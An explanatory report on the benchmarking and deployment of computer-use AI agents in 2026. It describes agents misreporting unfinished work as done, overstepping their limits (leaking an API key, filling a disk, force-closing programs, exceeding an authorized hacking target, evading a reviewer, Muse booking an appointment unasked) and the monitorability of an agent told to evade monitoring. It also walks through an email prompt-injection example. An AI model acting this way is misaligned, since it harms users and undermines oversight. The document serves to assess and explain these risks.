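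Long benchmarks are expensive to run. GPT-5.4 costs about $4,000 on one of them, so Aggarwal and colleagues looked for small samples that would give similar results. They described each task by how well every agent had done on it, and treated two tasks as close together if the same agents tended to succeed or fail on both. A computer search then chose the sample with the smallest "energy distance" from the whole benchmark:

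2 × (average distance between sample tasks and all tasks) − (average distance within the sample) − (average distance within the whole benchmark)

The first part keeps the sample typical of the benchmark. The second favors variety, so the search doesn't pick 50 nearly identical tasks. The researchers tested the method by leaving out one agent at a time and checking whether the sample still predicted that agent's result. They selected 50 tasks from a pool of 295 for OSWorld, and 52 from a pool of 63 for OSWorld 2.0.

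These are some of the results, with partial credit on both benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Model and reasoning setting | Score | Average time | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 seconds | not given |
| OSWorld | GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 seconds | not given |
| OSWorld | GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | 127 seconds | $0.71 |
| OSWorld | Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 seconds | $0.11 |
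| OSWorld 2.0 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 59.9% | not given | $2.91 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra, high | 75.0% | 15 minutes | $7.39 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 76.9% | 21 minutes | not given |

The students who set OSWorld's human score took a median of 112 seconds per task, so Astra is now about as fast as a beginner on short tasks, and possibly faster. On OSWorld 2.0 it took 15 to 21 minutes, while the median human time across the full set of tasks is about 1.6 hours. This gives Brockman's remark some support, but the human time is for completed tasks, and Astra earned only about three quarters of the credit.

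Astra was also faster and scored slightly higher in these tests than in OpenAI's simulation, which gave a time of 40 minutes. OpenAI may have used a higher reasoning setting, and the tasks were not all the same. The simulation at least doesn't seem to have overstated Astra's speed.

The cheapest model that performs well depends on the length of the task. On the short tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched Astra's best score for less than a sixth of the price. On the long tasks, it was still cheaper but scored 15 points lower than Astra on its high setting. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, matched Astra on the short tasks but took 4.4 times as long.

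Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older Google model, took 492 seconds per short task at its lowest reasoning setting but only 268 seconds at the medium one. At the lowest setting, it wrote fewer tokens but kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet through key combinations. It needed 56 steps, compared with 32.5 at the medium setting, and scored 33.6%, compared with 57.6%.

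A faster connection to the desktop also slowed Astra down. It cut the time the computer took per task from 12.7 seconds to 0.3, but the total time per task rose from 89.5 seconds to 99. Screenshots now arrived before programs had reacted, as in the earlier Save As example, so the agent spent more time waiting and rechecking the screen.

Grouping several actions into one reply saved time. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited Astra to one action per reply, its score on the short tasks stayed at 91.6%, but the average time rose from 127 seconds to 183. A company can therefore make an agent noticeably faster by changing the harness, without improving the model.

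### Office work from screenshots alone

OSWorld 2.0 lets agents write code, which makes it hard to tell how well they handle windows and menus. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved*, which reports results from a benchmark without this problem. The benchmark has 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, each with a short brief and one or more files to edit. For example, a task might ask the agent to fill in a missing total in a spreadsheet and save the file.

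The agents saw only screenshots of the files and worked with clicks and keystrokes, without an accessibility tree or direct access to the files. They also couldn't read a spreadsheet from the page's source code, because the web version of Office draws much of its interface as an image. Most tasks allowed 120 turns, and a turn could include several actions. A program then checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit.

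GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. These scores are again averages with partial credit, but they are close to completion rates. The leading models lost most of their points on two tasks that required following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 100% and Astra scored 99.9%.

Artificial Analysis tried several ways to make the tasks harder, but none produced fair tasks that separated the best models on browser use. Its conclusion that such work is "solved" is reasonable for short, clearly described jobs in these three programs. It doesn't extend to work like OSWorld 2.0's expense claim, where the agent has to work out which numbers belong in the form.

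The company then gave the models the same briefs and files, with tools for running code and no browser. The top models scored two to three points higher, at a third to half of the cost. An attempt by Terra cost about $0.09 with code and $0.17 in the browser, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. On a separate set of 25 longer banking tasks, code cut Terra's costs by about 80%. These results count against Steelman Labs' expectation that working through the interface would be more efficient than writing code, at least when the agent can open the files directly.

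Five of the models, including Terra and Opus 5.5, lost no points through mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. Among the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined closely, misreading the screen accounted for 48% to 100% of the points each model lost.

The agents rarely mentioned these errors. In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without naming any limitation. Artificial Analysis gives one figure for all the models together, so the rate for the best ones may be different. Agents also report that they have finished when they have made no mistakes, so the message barely helps the user decide which files to check.

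Running the job again and comparing results would catch only some of the errors. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the lost points were on items the model got wrong in every attempt.

### What to look for in a reported score

- The version of the benchmark, including the date of its release.
- The subset of tasks, such as "offline", and how many tasks it contains.
- The metric, which may be binary completion or a partial score.
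- The harness, including whether the agent could run code, take several actions per turn or see full-size screenshots.
- The step budget and the reasoning setting.
- The number of runs, and whether the score is their average or the best of them.
- Who ran the test: the model's maker, a competitor, the benchmark's authors or someone with no stake in the result.

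## 2026: agents on people's own computers

Testers restore a benchmark's virtual machine after each attempt, so an agent that deletes the wrong folder or pays the wrong person does no lasting harm. A personal computer isn't reset this way, and its owner is logged in to bank, email and shopping accounts, so an agent's mistakes can lose the owner real money.

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel the subscriptions she no longer uses. Her bank statement lists the payments, but only years of emails and browsing history show which services she still uses. Some of those emails are private and unrelated to the task. If the agent cancels an old storage plan, the company may delete ten years of photographs. Anyone can also send her an email written to mislead the agent.

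Researchers have mostly tested these difficulties one at a time.

### MyPCBench: a desktop with a past

*MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a Linux desktop built to look as though somebody has used it for years. Its owner is Michael Scott, the manager of a paper company in the television comedy *The Office*. His records contain 1,812 bank transactions, 2,398 emails, 679 calendar events, 402 food deliveries and 10,746 web page visits. He is already logged in to 17 web apps that imitate real services, such as Gringotts for Chase Bank and HangryDash for DoorDash.

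The records are consistent with one another. Michael's trip to Philadelphia shows up as a booking, two bank charges, a calendar block, two boarding passes, three emails and some chat messages. If the agent orders food, a charge appears at the bank and a confirmation arrives by email.

Jang and colleagues read 2,749 requests from users of OpenClaw, a personal agent, and adapted some of them into 184 tasks about the life of one person, Michael. In one task, the agent has to check that Pam is among his contacts and then send her $100 with a memo. In another, it has to work out what he usually tips on food deliveries, which isn't recorded anywhere. In a third, it has to determine whether his credit card can cover trips to both Jamaica and Barbados.

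Each agent had 100 turns and could use a command line as well as the mouse and keyboard. A language model then judged the screenshots and actions against 3 to 13 criteria for each task.

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Completion with seven or more apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | 81.8% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 65.4% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 54.1% | 4.5% |
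| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.0% | 48.8% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 7.6% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2.7% | 7.0% | 0% |

Opus 4.6 finished about 102 of the 184 tasks. It completed 66% of the tasks that needed only one app. The percentages in the last column are consistent with a group of 22 tasks, of which Opus completed eight, Sonnet three and GPT-5.5 one.

Task length is probably a bigger obstacle than the need to use personal history. Sonnet 4.6 completed 39.1% of Jang and colleagues' tasks, taking an average of 46 steps, but only 8.3% of OSWorld 2.0's, which took it an average of 253 steps. Personal history doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle for Opus, the best model. Jang and colleagues list inferring a habit among the hardest kinds of task, but Opus completed nine of the 11 tasks of this kind. It completed only seven of the 13 that asked for a single fact, though with groups this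 small the difference could be chance.

Jang and colleagues also sorted 884 failed criteria by cause. In 354 cases the agent stopped too early, and in 323 it never opened an app that the task required. OpenAI's models made 235 of the early stops. An agent with a command line tends to find the answer there and stop before doing what the user asked, so they had given OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents a hint about using both tools. The smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, also did worse with the command line than without it, when its partial score was 20.2%.

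Only 31 failures involved made-up personal details, but on a real computer these could be among the most harmful, because an invented account number looks as plausible as a correct one.

The scores come from a single run per task, and Opus was still gaining when it reached the turn limit. Newer models have overtaken all six on other tests and would probably do better here too. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a later benchmark, points out that MyPCBench has only one user and keeps each instruction fixed. Michael's records are also unusually tidy because one program generated them to be consistent, whereas a real person's calendar may still list a trip she canceled by phone.

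### Pop-ups, moved windows and lost connections

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the kinds of interruptions that happen on people's computers. It adds nine common disturbances to each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, making 3,321 test cases. The table gives the success rates of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate screens, and of an improved agent that Sun and colleagues built from it.

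| Disturbance | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 27.8% |
| Pop-ups | 10.3% | 21.5% |
| Changed screen resolution | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| Marks on the screen | 23.3% | 27.3% |
| Subtitles on the screen | 22.8% | 26.5% |
| Several programs open at once | 19.3% | 21.2% |
| Accidental click | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| Program minimized | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| No network connection | 22.0% | 23.1% |
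| Login check | 10.5% | 20.2% |

The original model succeeded less than half as often when pop-ups appeared. It clicked on them even when they weren't covering the button it needed. After an accidental click opened a Help menu, it turned to the menu instead of the file it had been creating. When the network was down, it kept trying.

The login check is a different kind of problem, because the agent didn't know the password. The improved agent has a second component that checks for such faults and requests a restart of the test environment. On a personal computer, the agent would have to ask the owner to log in.

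Sun and colleagues also trained the improved agent on disturbed desktops, using 128 of the benchmark's own tasks, so some of its gains may come from familiarity with those tasks. Their published averages, 18.7% for the original model and 22.9% for the improved one, include the undisturbed tasks. Without the undisturbed tasks, the averages are 18.1% and 22.3%.

These results are weak evidence about the agents people use now. None of the models is newer than 2025, and the general ones did badly even without disturbances. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 4.2%, probably because the test setup didn't suit it. Anthropic had reported 14.9% for its predecessor with a limit of 15 steps.

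There is some evidence that newer models still misread a changing screen. In Desktop-Delta Bench, Pillai and colleagues showed eight families of models sets of three shuffled screenshots from recordings of office work. In 105 of the 463 sets, one screenshot came from a different recording, much as an old window or the wrong version of a file might appear during real work. The models had to identify the stray screenshot, if there was one, and put the rest in order. The best result on the sets with a stray screenshot was 65.7%, compared with about 8% for guessing. However, the screenshots could be minutes apart, which makes this task harder than seeing what changed after one's own last click.

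Noticing a problem is useful only if the agent then stops. Pillai and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, BLIND-ACT, in which agents carried on in 60% to 90% of situations that were ambiguous, unsafe or impossible.

### A leaked key and a full disk

An agent can also do harm while making progress on what the user asked for. *OSWORLD 2.0* includes separate checks for harmful side effects in some of its tasks. One agent uploaded a software project to GitLab, a site for sharing code, but the project included a file containing a secret API key. Anyone who can read such a key may be able to use the owner's account and run up charges.

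In a task about mixing audio, an agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 megabytes of free space. It downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and the disk filled up. In another task, an agent met an unexpected message and repeatedly forced LibreOffice to close, ignoring warnings about recovering documents. Doing this on a person's own computer, rather than a test machine, could lose hours of unsaved work.

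Yuan and colleagues give examples of these side effects but no overall rate. They do report rates for two ways of getting around obstacles, based on 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden data from a program in about 14%. They treat both as safety concerns. Bypassing the interface may be safe, as when a script edits the user's own spreadsheet, but extracting hidden data is harder to justify on a computer full of private records.

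The leaked key may be the most instructive case, because the agent stayed within its instructions. The user wanted the project online, but a careful colleague would have looked through the files first and asked about the key.

### Instructions planted in emails and web pages

Some harm is deliberate, as in the prompt injection attacks that OpenAI tried on Operator. Suppose the user with the unwanted subscriptions receives an email that looks like a renewal notice. Near the bottom, in pale gray type, the sender has written that any AI assistant should forward her latest bank statement to an address for "verification". The agent has to read the email to do its job, and the model receives both the user's request and the sender's instruction as text. If it fails to tell them apart, it may obey the sender.

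AgentHijack doesn't include attacks that plant instructions for the agent, since its disturbances have no malicious intent. When OpenAI tried such attacks on Operator in 2025, nearly a quarter worked. OpenAI gives no comparable rate in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, and Astra's better results on other safety tests don't show how well it resists planted instructions.

Even a low rate of successful attacks would be a problem, because attackers can repeat an attack with little effort. If an email fooled one agent in 1,000, a sender who reached a million agents would succeed about 1,000 times. A test also covers only the attacks its designers thought of, and attackers can keep rewriting an email until it works.

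An agent's maker can limit the damage from a successful attack by restricting what the agent can access and do. An agent with no access to a card number can't reveal it, and one that needs approval to send email can't quietly forward a bank statement.

### Dots and Muse

By late 2026, millions of people had access to agents that work without supervision for much of the time. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, for Pro subscribers in September and opened them to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, on December 2. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the launch was limited because Dots needed a lot of computing power and OpenAI wanted to learn how people used them.

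*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the wider release as a challenge to Meta's agent, Muse, which also launched in September. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts. The figure had passed 11 million by November 9, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026).

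Both products can work without taking over the user's own machine. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps the user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that Muse gives each user a virtual machine. Using a separate machine protects the files on the user's laptop from an agent's mistakes, but not the mail, bank and shopping accounts the user has connected.

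Operator waited for a request, while both new agents can keep working after the user has left. They may look for things on their own but are supposed to ask before they commit the user to anything:

| | May do unasked | Asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Dots | Notice a higher internet bill and look for a better deal; watch apartment listings; check a shop's price-match policy | Requesting a refund; making a purchase |
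| Muse | Continue comparing gifts after the user closes the app | Sending an email; making a purchase |

The Dots examples come mostly from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. In one, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks whether the shop will match the price, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Faisal's *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK* (2026) lists emails and purchases among the actions for which Muse needs approval. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) adds that each purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method.

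*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the system Dots use to pay. The agent receives a payment token instead of the card details, which keeps the card number from a dishonest website. The user confirms each purchase with Face ID, the iPhone's face scan, and so has a chance to stop a wrong order.

Caution about money also matches public opinion. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend money for them.

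Users can loosen some of these limits, and may not realize how much they have allowed. Matt Robb, who was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, had turned on a setting that let Muse answer messages. In late September, Muse arranged for a buyer to collect the keyboard from Robb's building in Toronto. Robb was out and didn't know about the pickup, but Muse's reply suggested that he was home. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), which draws on a report in The Guardian.

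Robb had expected Muse to ask again before anyone visited. He thought he had given it permission to answer questions, but answering a question can also mean agreeing to an appointment. The worst result here was a short wait, though telling a stranger when someone is home could do more harm.

### One purchase under two confirmation policies

A confirmation policy sets when an agent must stop and ask the user for approval. Requiring approval more often makes serious mistakes less likely, but it takes more of the user's time and delays tasks.

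Suppose a user tells an agent, "Order a new water filter for the fridge, under $50." The agent finds last year's receipt in her email and a shop that sells the same filter for $38. The shop's page defaults to a subscription that sends a new filter every three months, and the agent overlooks this.

| Time | Approval for every purchase | Standing permission up to $50 |
|---|---|---|
| 11:40 p.m. | The agent fills the basket and asks for approval | The agent fills the basket and pays $38 |
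| Overnight | The order waits | The shop packs the filter |
| 7:30 a.m. | The user notices "every three months" in the summary and has the agent change it | The user sees that her filter is on its way |
| Three months later | Nothing happens | A second filter arrives and the shop charges another $38 |

If the agent had ordered a single filter, the standing permission would have been better, because the filter would have shipped sooner and the user would have had nothing to read.

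Let p be the chance that the agent has made a mistake, d the chance that the user notices it when asked, L the cost of the mistake, and c the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

With p = 5%, d = 80% and L = $38, asking saves an average of $1.52 per purchase. If the interruption takes 25 cents' worth of the user's time, the agent should ask. When archiving a newsletter, where a mistake costs perhaps 50 cents, asking saves two cents, so the agent should go ahead. Before deleting photographs that the owner values at $5,000, it should ask even if the chance of a mistake is one in 1,000, because asking saves about $4.

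The value of d depends on how many approval requests the user gets. A user who gets 40 a day will start approving them without reading, so an agent that asks about everything may protect her less than one that asks only about payments and deletions.

Dots and Muse currently require approval for each purchase, but other permissions are adjustable. OpenAI's settings for apps connected to ChatGPT include "Always ask", which requires approval even for reading, and "Allow read actions", which lets ChatGPT read without asking. The second setting may help an attacker who has planted an instruction, because the agent can open private records before anyone approves anything.

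ChatGPT's desktop app offers a similar choice. By default, it can read and edit files in one workspace and asks the user for permission before going beyond it or using the internet. With "Auto-review", software, rather than the user, reviews those requests. With "Full access", ChatGPT can edit any file on the computer and run commands over the network without approval, which OpenAI warns "significantly increases the risk of data loss, leaks, or unexpected behavior".

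Automatic review avoids tiring the user, and it sharply reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in OpenAI's computer-use safety test. But OpenAI warns that the reviewer can make mistakes. It could probably detect a command that deletes a folder, but it may not detect that the user wanted only one filter.

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can also send a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. OpenAI says that if no reply comes, the model makes sensible assumptions about minor matters but waits on consequential ones. This saves time as long as the model can tell which matters are minor. In Robb's case, Muse went ahead with a decision that he wanted to make himself.

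### OpenAI's test of whether a model stays within its limits

Confirmation policies work only if the agent follows them. When OpenAI released Astra, it reported a test of whether models exceed their permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases, while Astra did so in none.

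OpenAI's results table lists this hacking test under ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The test gives the model an authorized target and checks whether it attacks something else when it gets stuck. Sol's 48% therefore doesn't measure how often it overstepped in everyday jobs, and customers used it with safeguards on.

Astra's result of zero is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases in its announcement. If a model never oversteps in n independent attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 3% after 100 attempts and 0.3% after 1,000.

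In a second test, closer to ordinary use, OpenAI checked whether Astra would try to get around a refusal from the automatic reviewer. Astra never did, even when the reviewer was easy to evade and the task was otherwise impossible. Sol had done so in 0.29% of cases.

OpenAI's two tests both involve a clear boundary. The agent that published the API key had permission to upload the project, and Muse had permission to answer Robb's buyer, so a model could score perfectly on both tests and still make either mistake.

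OpenAI also runs software that reads Astra's written reasoning and actions and stops activity that looks unauthorized. However, the company found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where it told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks Astra still struggles to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require.

Early customers were pleased. Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, said in OpenAI's September announcement that Astra's "excellent computer use, writing, and codebase understanding" had improved his company's testing "right out of the box". OpenAI chose which customers to quote, but Ortiz also describes the reception of Dots as generally positive.

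Such reports are compatible with the leaked key and the unwanted appointment. If an agent made a serious mistake in one job out of 50, a customer who tried it on 20 jobs would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no serious mistakes, but could expect about ten over 500 jobs.
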